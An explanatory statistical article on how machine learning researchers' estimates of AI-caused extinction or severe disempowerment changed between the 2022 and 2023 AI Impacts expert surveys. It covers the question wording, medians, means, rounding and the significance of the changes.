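# How machine learning researchers' answers about AI extinction risk changed between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys

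## The two surveys and the questions they asked about extinction

In the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had recently published at leading machine learning venues how likely advanced AI is to lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer to the question that all respondents received was 5 percent in both years, while the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. AI Impacts also asked two direct questions about extinction in both years, and the median answers to these stayed at 5 and 10 percent.

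The figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, has run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The questions about catastrophe fill only a few lines of the questionnaire, which takes about 15 minutes to complete. Elsewhere in it, respondents estimate when machines will be able to fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do a surgeon's job, and give their views on what drives progress in the field and how much society should prioritise safety research.

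### Dates, publications and funders

AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August and received 738 responses, some of them partial. It ran the 2023 survey from 11 to 24 October, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. The number of respondents grew mainly because AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues for the 2023 survey, up from two conferences for the 2022 survey.

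OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced large language models to a mass public, on 30 November 2022. The first survey had closed almost four months earlier, and the second opened more than ten months later. Even the 2023 respondents had seen none of the models of the past three years, so neither set of answers is a guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

AI Impacts posted the first results on 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed, on a web page titled *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 results appeared on a similar page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and in a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported both surveys together in a paper with the preprint's title, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.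 The preprint is easier to use for the direct extinction questions because it has a table with the 2022 and 2023 means side by side, while the journal version has only a bar chart.

In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues name two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 survey but never paid for it, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Grace addresses possible funding bias in the FAQ, saying that money for this kind of work was easy to find, which left little reason to please any funder, and that much of it went to respondents as payment for taking part. Grace ran the survey, so this is not an independent assessment. A sponsor hoping for alarming numbers would also have had no reason to want them to fall, which probably matters more for a comparison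 between years. The questions and anonymised answers are public, so anyone can check the calculations.

### The long-run impact question

The question that went to everyone depends on the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defined as existing when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a jury member. It also told them to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, so HLMI could exist even if people kept most jobs.

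In the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts published as respondents saw it, the definition of HLMI appears directly above the question. The question asked respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist one day, and to judge how good or bad its overall effect on humanity would be in the long run. They divided 100 percent among five options that ran from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with a neutral option in the middle and a moderately good and a moderately bad one on either side of it. The questionnaire gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best outcome and human extinction as an example of the worst. The 5 percent median, the 14 and 9 percent means and the 48 and 38 percent shares all refer to the percentages respondents gave the last option, "extremely bad".

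This question is conditional, because respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10 percent chance that it turns out extremely badly if it does. This researcher should answer 10 percent, although the overall chance that HLMI exists and turns out extremely badly is only 8 percent (0.8 × 0.1). Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can therefore consistently give a high probability.

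The last category also covers more than extinction, which appears in brackets as an example. A respondent who feared a permanent worldwide tyranny, for instance, could reasonably have included that outcome too. Because of this ambiguity, AI Impacts added direct questions in 2022 to find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad".

### The three direct questions

All three direct questions begin "What probability do you put on" and concern the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

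The three extinction questions have the same opening and outcome but differ in cause or time limit. In the general question, the cause is "future AI advances" and there is no time limit. The loss-of-control question also has no time limit, but its cause is narrower, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems." The 100-year question repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end. AI Impacts introduced that version in 2023, so it has no earlier figure to compare with.

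| Question | What sets it apart | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact question | Divides 100 percent among five outcomes of HLMI | 559 | 2,704 |
| General extinction question | Any future AI advances, no time limit | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control question | Only human inability to control AI, no time limit | 162 | 661 |
| 100-year question | Any future AI advances, next 100 years | Not asked | 655 |

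Even the direct questions combine extinction with "disempowerment", which covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power over what happens to them. The 2022 questionnaire gave no further definition. A respondent who thought extinction very unlikely but a permanent loss of power fairly likely should have given a high probability. "Extinction risk" is shorthand for this wider category whenever it refers to these results.

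The direct questions also don't assume that HLMI will exist. They cover harm from AI well short of HLMI, such as a weapon that people design with the help of a narrower system, and respondents can give a lower probability if they think very advanced AI may never be built. A respondent could therefore consistently give a higher or lower probability for a direct question than for "extremely bad".

A catastrophe that happens because people cannot control AI is one of the catastrophes that AI advances could cause, and a catastrophe within 100 years is one of those that could happen at any time. A consistent person would therefore not give either of the narrower direct questions a higher probability than the general one. But no respondent answered more than one of the three, so no individual contradicted themselves even though the median for loss of control was higher than the median for the general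 question. As AI Impacts noted of the 2022 results, answers from different random groups need not be consistent with each other.

### Why some groups are so small

Of the 738 people surveyed, 149 answered this question. AI Impacts never showed it to most of the other 589. In several parts of the survey, the software randomly assigns each respondent one of several questions. This lets AI Impacts ask about more topics without making the questionnaire longer, and test whether small differences in wording change the answers.

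In 2023 about half the respondents received the general extinction question, and about a quarter received each of the other two. The three groups gave 2,637 answers in total, equal to 95 percent of everyone who took part. Grace suggests in the FAQ that people who believe only a handful of respondents answered the extinction questions looked at one version and missed the others. In 2022 AI Impacts put a direct question to only a random part of its respondents. Each of them saw one of the two versions, and together they gave 311 answers.

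The long-run impact question went to every respondent in both years, so random assignment did not affect how many people answered it. In 2023, respondents had to answer it to continue, and 97 percent did. Only 559 of 738 respondents answered it in 2022, probably because some left early. That year, 27 percent did not finish the questionnaire.

In 2022, AI Impacts made one exception to the random draw, for respondents who had already taken the 2016 survey or a 2019 follow-up by other researchers. It gave them the questions they had received before, so that it could compare the same people's answers over time. The 2016 survey did not include the direct extinction questions.

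Respondents see a randomly assigned version, so each group should resemble respondents as a whole, apart from chance differences known as sampling error. This error tends to be larger in smaller groups. The 2022 figures for the direct questions come from about 150 people each, so they are considerably less precise than the 2023 figures, which come from between 655 and 1,321 people each.

AI Impacts also drew a new sample in 2023. Some people may have taken part both times, but the published comparison is between two groups, so it cannot show how many researchers changed their minds, or in which direction.

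### Median, mean and 10 percent share

Each respondent gives a probability, and AI Impacts summarizes the hundreds or thousands of answers with a few numbers. Suppose five researchers answer 0, 2, 5, 10 and 33 percent.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. Here it is 5 percent, with two people below and two above. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 50 divided by 5, or 10 percent. The 10 percent share is the percentage of people who gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Two of the five did, so the share is 40 percent.

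Under that last definition, the figures of 48 percent for 2022 and 38 percent for 2023 include people who answered exactly 10 percent. In one passage Grace and colleagues describe the share as people who gave "a greater than 10% chance", but the chart beside it and the paper's abstract count answers of 10 percent or higher. The difference can be large when people answer in round numbers. In the five-person example, leaving out the researcher who answered exactly 10 would lower the share from 40 to 20 percent.

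A median of 5 percent means that the middle answer was a 1 in 20 chance of the bad outcome, not that 5 percent of researchers expect extinction. At least half of all respondents therefore gave 5 percent or more. In the example, three of the five did, and none of them thought the outcome more likely than not.

Two imaginary groups of 100 researchers illustrate the difference. In the first, everyone gives extinction a 5 percent chance. In the second, five people answer 100 percent and the other 95 answer zero. The statement that 5 percent of researchers expect extinction is true only of the second group. The mean is 5 percent in both groups, but the median is 5 percent in the first and zero in the second.

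The 10 percent share is the percentage of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10 percent or more. In 2023 it was 38 percent, which does not mean that researchers put the chance of that outcome at 38 percent.

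## Answers to the question about long-run impact, 2022 and 2023

The long-run impact question is the only question about catastrophe that large groups were asked in the same words in both years, so it is the best evidence of how answers changed.

The five answers had to add up to 100 percent, so anyone who gave less to "extremely bad" had to give more to another answer. The results for all five come from the pages where AI Impacts published the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

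| Outcome of HLMI | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

The 2022 means add up to 99 because of rounding. The medians add up to 60 in 2022 and 75 in 2023. Each median is the middle answer for one outcome, so the medians don't have to add up to 100. For example, if three researchers were each certain of a different outcome, the median for every outcome would be zero.

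Data cleaning does not explain the lower figures for "extremely bad" in 2023. Grace and colleagues list the answers they discarded in each survey, and none were to this question. In 2023, the survey software did not accept invalid answers to it.

### Where the probability went

The mean for "extremely bad" fell by 5 points and the mean for "on balance bad" rose by 1, so the two bad outcomes together fell from 31 to 27 percent. The two good outcomes together rose from 50 to 52 percent, and the neutral outcome rose from 18 to 21. On average, respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones by 19 points in 2022 and by 25 points in 2023.

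The total probability respondents gave to bad outcomes fell from 31% in 2022 to 27% in 2023. The share of that total on the worst outcome fell more, from nearly half (14 percentage points) to a third (9).

Each rounded mean can be off by up to half a point, so a 1-point difference between two means could be anything from almost 0 to almost 2 points. The 5-point fall is too large to be due to rounding alone.

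### Did answers move away from both extremes?

In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues write that mean answers "shifted slightly away from extreme outcomes", both good and bad. The mean probability given to the two extreme outcomes together did fall, from 38 percent in 2022 to 32 percent in 2023, but 5 of those 6 points came from the extremely bad outcome.

The mean for "extremely good" fell from 24 percent in 2022 to 23 percent in 2023. It would have fallen to about 15 percent if researchers had simply become more moderate and "extremely good" had shrunk in the same proportion as "extremely bad".

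A fall of 1 point could easily be due to chance. The published results include no standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) for this question, but in the preprint Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 22 to 26 points for the questions that asked directly about extinction. If the answers to this question were spread similarly, the standard error of the change in "extremely good" would be a little over 1 point, about the size of the change.

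The medians for the three middle outcomes each rose by 5 points from 2022 to 2023, although the chart's caption limits the shift to the means. The medians for the two extreme outcomes did not change. Because most people answer in round numbers, a median tends to move in steps of 5 or not at all, so these rises may exaggerate a modest change.

Answers moved away from the worst outcome, mostly towards neutral and moderately good ones. The mean probability given to the worst outcome fell by more than a third, so it is debatable whether the shift was "slight".

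The fall got little attention when the results came out. AI Impacts listed six findings in its announcement of the 2023 survey, starting with researchers' earlier expected dates for human-level performance. On extinction, it reported that the median respondent gave 5 percent or more and that a third to a half of participants gave 10 percent or more. Both statements are accurate, but they don't show that one of the shares had been 10 points higher the year before.

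### How individual researchers answered

In 2022, respondents gave an "extremely bad" long-run impact a mean probability of 14 percent, but their answers varied widely. A quarter gave it zero probability, while 9 percent gave it at least 50 percent, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

Some of the zeros may not have been firm opinions. In the 2022 questionnaire that AI Impacts published, all five boxes start at 0, with a running total underneath. A respondent whose answers reached 100 before the last box, the one for extinction, would have recorded a zero there without typing anything.

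In the preprint, Grace and colleagues use different cut-off points for 2023. They report that 57.8 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, 37.8 percent gave it at least 10 percent, and one in ten gave it at least 25 percent. The share who answered at least 25 percent in 2023 was about the same as the share who answered at least 50 percent in 2022. Answers of 50 percent or more had therefore almost certainly become rarer, since the 2023 group also includes everyone who answered between 25 and 50 percent.

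Many respondents were both hopeful and worried about HLMI. In 2023, 64 percent gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and 48 percent of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. They made up about 33 percent of all respondents (68 percent times 48 percent). Since 57.8 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, most of the people with this much worry thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

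In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was the same, 5 percent, for respondents in industry and in academia, and for those who had taken their first degree in Asia, in North America or elsewhere.

One comparison between groups is unsafe to quote because it conflicts with other results in the same paper, and at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10 percent, against 34 percent of the 621 who had thought little about them. Those percentages amount to about 1,000 people, but only about 1,020 respondents in the whole survey gave 10 percent or more, which would leave around 20 among the other 970. Another table puts the median for people who had thought more at 5 percent.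 If 71 percent of a group answer above 10 percent, its median must also be above 10 percent, so the two tables contradict each other if they define the group the same way.

### Could the fall in the 10 percent share be chance?

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a percentage, it depends only on the percentage and the number of people who answered.

For 2022, with 48 percent of 559 people, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 559), or about 2.1 percentage points. For 2023, with 38 percent of 2,704 people, it is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704), or about 0.9 points. Most of the uncertainty in the difference between the two years therefore comes from the smaller 2022 survey.

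The standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 0.9²), or about 2.3 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.5 points, to each side of the observed difference. The share therefore fell by an estimated 10 points, with an interval of 5.5 to 14.5 points.

The difference divided by its standard error, called z, is 10 / 2.3, or about 4.3. If nothing had really changed, z would be larger than 2 in either direction about one time in 20, and as large as 4.3 less than one time in 50,000.

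About 268 of the 559 respondents in 2022 gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. At the 2023 rate, about 212 would have done so. If the difference were due to chance alone, the fairly small 2022 sample would have had to include about 56 more such respondents than expected.

Grace and colleagues did not publish a test of this kind for the long-run impact question. The journal paper includes standard error bars on its chart of means, and significance tests for 39 forecasts of when machines will reach some milestone. Those tests compare trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest answers so that a few extreme dates don't distort the average. Trimming would suit the long-run impact question less well, because the very high probabilities it discards are part of what changed.

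Grace and colleagues preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, recording their plan in advance to guard against choosing tests to fit the results. A calculation from the published percentages lacks that safeguard, and a reader could have picked the 10 percent share from many figures because it looked striking. But even with 100 figures to choose from, the chance that any of them would differ this much through luck alone is below 0.2 percent.

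### The same test for the mean

The standard error of a mean depends on the standard deviation, which is unpublished for this question. However, because every answer lies between 0 and 100, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(m × (100 − m)), where m is the mean answer. It reaches that limit only if every respondent answers either 0 or 100.

The largest possible standard deviation is 34.7 points for the 2022 mean of 14 percent and 28.6 points for the 2023 mean of 9 percent. Dividing each by the square root of that year's number of respondents gives standard errors of about 1.5 and 0.55 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.6. Even in this worst case, the 5-point fall has a z of 3.2. If the 2022 mean was 13.5 before rounding, z is still about 2.9, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 200 times.

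The real answers were less spread out than that. The largest standard deviation that Grace and colleagues report for the direct extinction questions is 26 points. Assuming that value for both years, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, z is about 4.1, and the 95 percent interval for the fall in the mean is 2.6 to 7.4 points.

Sampling error is therefore not a plausible explanation for either fall. However, the calculation treats respondents in both years as random draws from the same kind of people, and it does not rule out other causes. In 2023, AI Impacts widened the range of venues and changed the order of some questions. Also, if the quarter of 2022 respondents who never answered this question were less worried than the rest, the 2022 figure of 48 percent was too high, and standard errors do not measure that kind of bias.

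## Why the median stayed at 5 percent while the mean fell

On the long-run impact question, the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5 percent while the mean fell by more than a third. Most of the fall in the mean came from respondents well above the middle, whose exact answers don't affect the median.

### People answer in round numbers

When a survey asks for a probability, few people write 6 or 13 percent. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence that people rounded such answers in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, some much more than others. The paper proposed treating each answer as a range. An answer of 5 percent would mean 4.5 to 5.5 percent from someone who rounds to whole numbers, and 2.5 to 7.5 percent from someone who rounds to the nearest five.

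*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, a working paper by Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari on the same survey, found that answers cluster at multiples of 10 and 5. About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale. Only about 5 percent did the reverse, according to the version published in 2022. Most answers about extinction are near the bottom of the scale, so 1 and 2 percent should be fairly common, along with 5 and 10.

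Machine learning researchers clearly round their answers, though perhaps less than the general public does. For 2023, Grace and colleagues list the median for each of the five outcomes in seven groups of respondents, such as people in industry and people who studied in Asia. Of these 35 medians, 32 are multiples of 5.

The median moves in jumps when answers cluster on a few numbers. If hardly anyone answers 6, 7, 8 or 9 percent, the median stays at 5 until enough people have moved to 10.

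In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace also worries that people who are not used to probabilities may write 5 percent when they mean something far smaller, perhaps 0.01 percent. That would be a serious problem for anyone using the 5 percent as a forecast, but it would affect a comparison between years less, unless the habit became more or less common between the surveys.

### How close the median came to moving

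The 2022 median was 5 percent, but it would have been 10 if about a dozen of the people who answered 5 had answered 10 instead. There were 559 answers, so the median was the 280th, and about 268 people had answered 10 percent or more.

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noticed something similar in the direct extinction questions, where the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%". Grace suggested this could explain why one of those questions had a median of 5 percent and the other 10 percent.

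In the 2022 survey, 48 percent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent, about a dozen people short of the half needed for a median of 10. Chance could easily account for a gap that small, because the standard error of the share is about 2.1 points. If the true share among all the researchers was 48 percent, about one sample in six would have produced a median of 10. AI Impacts would then have reported that the median halved between 2022 and 2023, with no difference in what researchers actually believed in either year.

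The 2023 median was much harder to move. About 38 percent of respondents gave a risk of at least 10 percent, which is 12 points short of half, so some 330 more would have had to do so to raise the median to 10 percent. Lowering the median would have taken somewhat fewer changes. About 58 percent gave at least 5 percent, and the median would have dropped below 5 percent if roughly 210 of them had answered less than that.

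The median did fall below 5 percent among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, since only 48 percent of them gave an answer of 5 percent or more, according to AI Impacts. That group may be small, and the survey paper concluded that seniority made little difference, but the result shows that a median of 5 percent is not guaranteed.

The median therefore moved from the top of the group who answered 5 to nearer its middle. Rounding could easily hide a real change of this kind. If the people who answered 5 held beliefs spread evenly between 2.5 and 7.5 percent, and made up 20 percent of respondents in both years, the median belief would have been about 7 percent in 2022 and 4.5 percent in 2023. These figures are only illustrative, since the assumptions are rough, particularly for 2022. Still, an unchanged median answer is weak evidence that the middle researcher's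 opinion was unchanged.

### Where the fall in the mean came from

The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more fell by 10 points. The smallest change that could produce this is for a tenth of respondents to answer 5 percent instead of 10, which would lower the mean by half a point. The mean fell by 5 points, so most of the fall must have come from lower or fewer answers in the upper part of the range.

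AI Impacts reported that in 2022, 25 percent of respondents answered 0 and 48 percent answered at least 10 percent, which leaves 27 percent in between. Even if everyone in between had answered just under 10 percent, they would have contributed no more than 2.7 points to the mean of 14 percent. The respondents who answered at least 10 percent must therefore have contributed at least 11.3 points, so their average answer was at least 23.5 percent (11.3 / 0.48).

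In 2023, the mean answer was 9 percent. The shares in the preprint by Grace and colleagues imply that 20 percent of respondents answered at least 5 percent but less than 10, which contributed at least 1 percentage point to the mean (0.20 × 5). The 37.8 percent who answered at least 10 percent therefore contributed at most 8 points, so their average answer was at most 21.2 percent (8 / 0.378).

The average answer in this more worried group therefore fell, whatever the other respondents wrote. A more realistic estimate is that it fell from about 27 to about 20 percent. This assumes that the 27 percent of respondents in between averaged 4 in 2022, that everyone in the 5-to-10 range answered 5 in 2023, and that those below 5 averaged 1. On the same assumptions, the group's contribution to the mean fell from about 13 points to between 7 and 8, while the contribution from everyone else rose slightly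 because there were more of them.

The average among respondents who answered 10 percent or more fell between the two surveys. If a tenth of all respondents had only changed their answers from 10 percent to 5 percent, that average would have risen to about 31 percent, because the lowest answers would have left the group.

Much of the change was in the highest answers. In 2022, about 50 people, or 9 percent of respondents, put the risk at 50 percent or higher. Their answers contributed at least 4.5 percentage points to the mean, or about a third of it. The share of respondents giving such high answers had tripled since 2016, then fell in 2023, but the median was 5 percent in all three surveys.

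The two years are easier to compare if each year's answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The 60th percentile, for example, is the answer that 60 percent of respondents were at or below.

| Position in the line | Answer in 2022 | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 0% | Below 5% |
| 50th percentile (median) | 5% | 5% |
| 60th percentile | At least 10% | At least 5%, below 10% |
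| About the 90th percentile | About 50% | About 25% |

Answers fell at the 60th percentile, so the change was not confined to a few very worried people. The answer at the 90th percentile roughly halved. If everyone in the top tenth had answered 25 points lower, that alone would have lowered the mean by 2.5 points, half of the total fall, without changing the median. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more would also have stayed the same, as long as everyone in the top tenth remained in that group.

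### An example with 20 researchers

The table shows the same pattern in two imaginary groups of 20 researchers. It sorts each group's answers from lowest to highest, so the answers in a row have the same rank but may come from different people.

| Position | First survey | Second survey | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| 6 to 8 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | None |
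| 9 to 11 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | None |
| 12 and 13 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | −0.5 points |
| 14 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 15 and 16 | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | −1 point |
| 17 and 18 | 30, 30 | 20, 20 | −1 point |
| 19 | 50 | 30 | −1 point |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | −1.5 points |

In this 20-person example, the answers add up to 280 in the first survey and 180 in the second, so the mean falls from 14 to 9 percent. The median is halfway between the 10th and 11th answers, which are both 5 in each survey, so it stays at 5 percent. The share who answer at least 10 percent falls from nine people (45 percent) to seven (35 percent). These shares can't match the real 48 and 38 percent exactly because each person is 5 percent of the group.

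The two people who go from 10 to 5 percent account for the whole fall in the 10 percent share but only a tenth of the fall in the mean. Half of the fall in the mean comes from the two most worried people, whose changes don't affect the share.

The real answers could have changed in other ways and still given the same three results. In the example, the lowest 11 answers are the same in both years, but there is no reason to think this was true of the real answers.

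### What each figure measures

The median is the best short summary of what a typical respondent thought, but it is a poor measure of change. It can stay the same when answers above or below it change a lot, and it can double when a dozen people change their answers.

The 10 percent share counts everyone who put the risk at 10 percent or more. A drop from 10 to 9 percent lowers the share as much as a drop from 80 to 0, and a drop from 80 to 20 doesn't affect it. Rounding can also exaggerate changes in the share. A researcher whose estimate drops from 8 to 7 percent may round to 10 the first time and 5 the second, so if many people's beliefs changed slightly, the share could change a lot. The fall in the share therefore doesn't show on its own that opinions changed much. The fall in the mean is better evidence, since small changes like these would barely have affected it.

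The mean gives every respondent equal weight, but very high answers affect it most. If one respondent in 2022 had answered 100 percent instead of 0, the mean would have risen by almost 0.2 percentage points. This sensitivity is a drawback for describing the typical researcher, but it is useful for combining all the opinions into one number, because a researcher who is nearly certain of disaster holds a very different view from one who says 10 percent.

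Journalists sometimes mistake the mean for a percentage of respondents. The technology news site The Decoder wrote of the 2023 survey: "Nine percent expect extremely negative effects, including the extinction of humanity." The 9 percent is the mean probability that respondents gave to such effects.

The article also reports other means as if they were shares of respondents. It says that 52 percent of respondents expect positive effects and 27 percent expect negative ones, but 52 percent is the sum of the mean probabilities for the two good outcomes, and 27 percent is the sum for the two bad ones. It later reports correctly that 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. This figure is so different from the 52 percent because it is a share of respondents rather than an average probability.

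Mistaking the means for shares of researchers also distorts the comparison between years. The fall from 14 to 9 percent would then suggest that about one researcher in 20 had stopped expecting a catastrophe and that the rest had not changed their views.

The error is harder to spot because, by coincidence, 9 percent of respondents in 2022 did give an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance. "Nine percent expect" would therefore have been a fair, if loose, description of that year's results. Anyone who compared that figure with the 2023 mean of 9 percent would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

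## Answers to the questions that asked directly about extinction

Answers to the long-run impact question fell between the two surveys, but the median answers to the two direct questions about extinction that AI Impacts asked in both years stayed the same. The mean rose by half a point on the general extinction question and fell by about one point on the loss-of-control question. The groups that answered these questions in 2022 were small, so the surveys could have missed a moderate fall.

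| | General question, 2022 | General question, 2023 | Loss of control, 2022 | Loss of control, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 149 | 1,321 | 162 | 661 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Standard deviation | 22.1 points | 23 points | 26.2 points | 26 points |
| Interquartile range | 19 points | 19 points | 29 points | 29 points |
| 10 percent share | Below 50% | 47% | At least 50% | 51% |

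The 2023 shares come from the journal paper by Grace and colleagues, and most of the other figures come from their preprint. Neither gives the 2022 shares, but the medians limit what those shares could be.

For each question, the interquartile range, which is the distance between the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list, was the same in both years. Since most people answer in round numbers, the middle half of the answers probably ran from 1 to 20 percent on the general question and from 1 to 30 percent on the question about loss of control.

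Grace and colleagues call the results for the two years "very similar", which is a fair description of the samples. Data cleaning did not produce this similarity, since in 2023 AI Impacts discarded only two answers to the direct questions, for being below 0 or above 100.

### What the medians reveal about the 2022 shares

In 2022, 149 people answered the general question, and their median answer was 5 percent, so at most 74 of them (49.7 percent) can have answered 10 percent or more. In 2023, 47 percent did. The share therefore fell by no more than about 3 points, and it may have risen.

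The limits are looser for loss of control. The median of the 162 answers in 2022 was 10 percent, so at least 81 people, half the group, answered 10 percent or more. That share was 51 percent in 2023, so it could have risen by at most about a point, but it could have fallen by much more. If 60 percent of the 2022 group had answered 10 percent or more, the median could still have been 10, and the share would have fallen by about 9 points. Counting the answers in the public data would give exact figures.

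In both 2022 and 2023, a small number of different answers could have moved either median between 5 and 10 percent. If about ten of the 661 people in the 2023 loss-of-control group had answered 5 percent instead of 10, both 2023 medians would have been 5 percent.

Because the shares are so close to half, small differences between groups can also move the median. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues report that the median answer on extinction was 10 percent for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent for those who took it in North America or Europe. The median was 9 percent for people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue and 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. It was 5 percent in both industry and academia.

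### How large a fall would have shown up

For the general question, the standard error of the 2022 share is about 4.1 points, assuming the share was close to half. The 2023 group was almost nine times as large, so its standard error is 1.4 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4.1² + 1.4²), or 4.3 points, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 8.5 points in either direction. The margin for the loss of control question is almost the same, 8.6 points, because it had slightly more answers than the general question in 2022 but only half as many in 2023.

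A real fall of 8.5 points would go undetected about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to make the observed fall smaller than that as larger. For the observed fall to exceed the margin four times in five, the real fall would have to be about 12 points on either question, or 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the margin plus 0.84).

The share fell by 10 points on the long-run impact question. If it had fallen by the same amount on one of the direct questions, this comparison would have failed to detect the change more than a third of the time. The lack of a clear fall in the 10 percent share is therefore weak evidence that there was no fall that large.

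A larger survey in 2023 would hardly have reduced the uncertainty. Nearly all the uncertainty for the general question comes from the 2022 sample of 149 people, so even an unlimited number of answers in 2023 would have left a margin of 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall, AI Impacts would have needed about 230 answers to the general question in 2022 and about 280 to the loss-of-control question.

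### The means are better evidence

The preprint gives exact means and standard deviations for both years, so the change in the mean can be calculated directly. On the general question, the standard error of the mean is 1.8 points for 2022 (22.1/√149) and 0.6 points for 2023 (23/√1,321), which makes the standard error of the difference 1.9 points.

| Question | Change in the mean | 95 percent interval | Fall that would show up four times in five |
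|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction question | +0.5 points | −3.3 to +4.3 | 5.4 points |
| Loss-of-control question | −1.1 points | −5.6 to +3.4 | 6.4 points |
| Average of the two | −0.3 points | −3.2 to +2.6 | 4.2 points |

The mean for the long-run impact question fell by 5 points. A fall of that size is outside the interval for the change in the general question's mean, but inside the interval for the loss-of-control question. The comparison was not certain to detect a 5-point fall on either question alone, and would have detected a real one on the general question about three times in four.

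Averaging the two changes makes the comparison more precise, because different people answered each question and their sampling errors partly cancel out. A fall of 5 points on both questions would have shown up in the average about nine times in ten. The interval for the average rules out a fall that large, but not one of 2 or 3 points.

Because the direct questions had higher means to begin with, a proportional fall might be a better comparison than a 5-point fall. The mean on the long-run impact question fell by more than a third. The same proportional fall would have lowered the mean to about 10 percent on the general question and about 13 percent on the loss-of-control question. The 2023 means were 6 points higher than that on both questions, and falls that large lie outside the intervals.

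The published 10 percent shares are consistent with a real fall of around 10 points. The means make a fall as large as the one on the long-run impact question unlikely, but they don't show that nothing changed.

### A gap between the two kinds of question

In 2022, the mean answer to the general extinction question was 15.7 percent, less than 2 points above the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome on the long-run impact question (14 percent). In 2023 the gap was about 7 points (16.2 against 9 percent). Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered both kinds of question, and AI Impacts chose at random who received the general one, so differences between the people answering cannot explain that year's gap.

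In 2023, answers of 10 percent or more were also higher on average for the general question than for the long-run impact question. On the general question, half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less, and about another 3 percent answered between 5 and 10. Together they contributed at most 2.8 points to the mean of 16.2. The remaining 47 percent must have contributed at least 13.4 points, so their average answer was at least 28 percent (13.4 / 0.47). The corresponding average on the long-run impact question was at most about 21 percent.

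In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues note that answers to the direct questions were close to those on the long-run impact question. They suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind may therefore have involved extinction or a similar loss of power. The medians fit that suggestion, since most of them are 5 percent. The 2023 means fit it less well, because the means for extremely bad outcomes and for extinction or a similar loss of power differ by almost a factor of two.

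Chance might have widened the difference between the changes in the long-run and direct answers, because few people answered the direct questions in 2022. The mean for the long-run impact question fell by 5 points between the surveys and the average of the two direct means fell by 0.3, a difference of 4.7 points. If answers to the long-run question were as widely spread as those to the direct questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points for the long-run change and about 1.9 for the 4.7-point difference. Sampling error alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 30, even allowing for the rounding of the long-run means.

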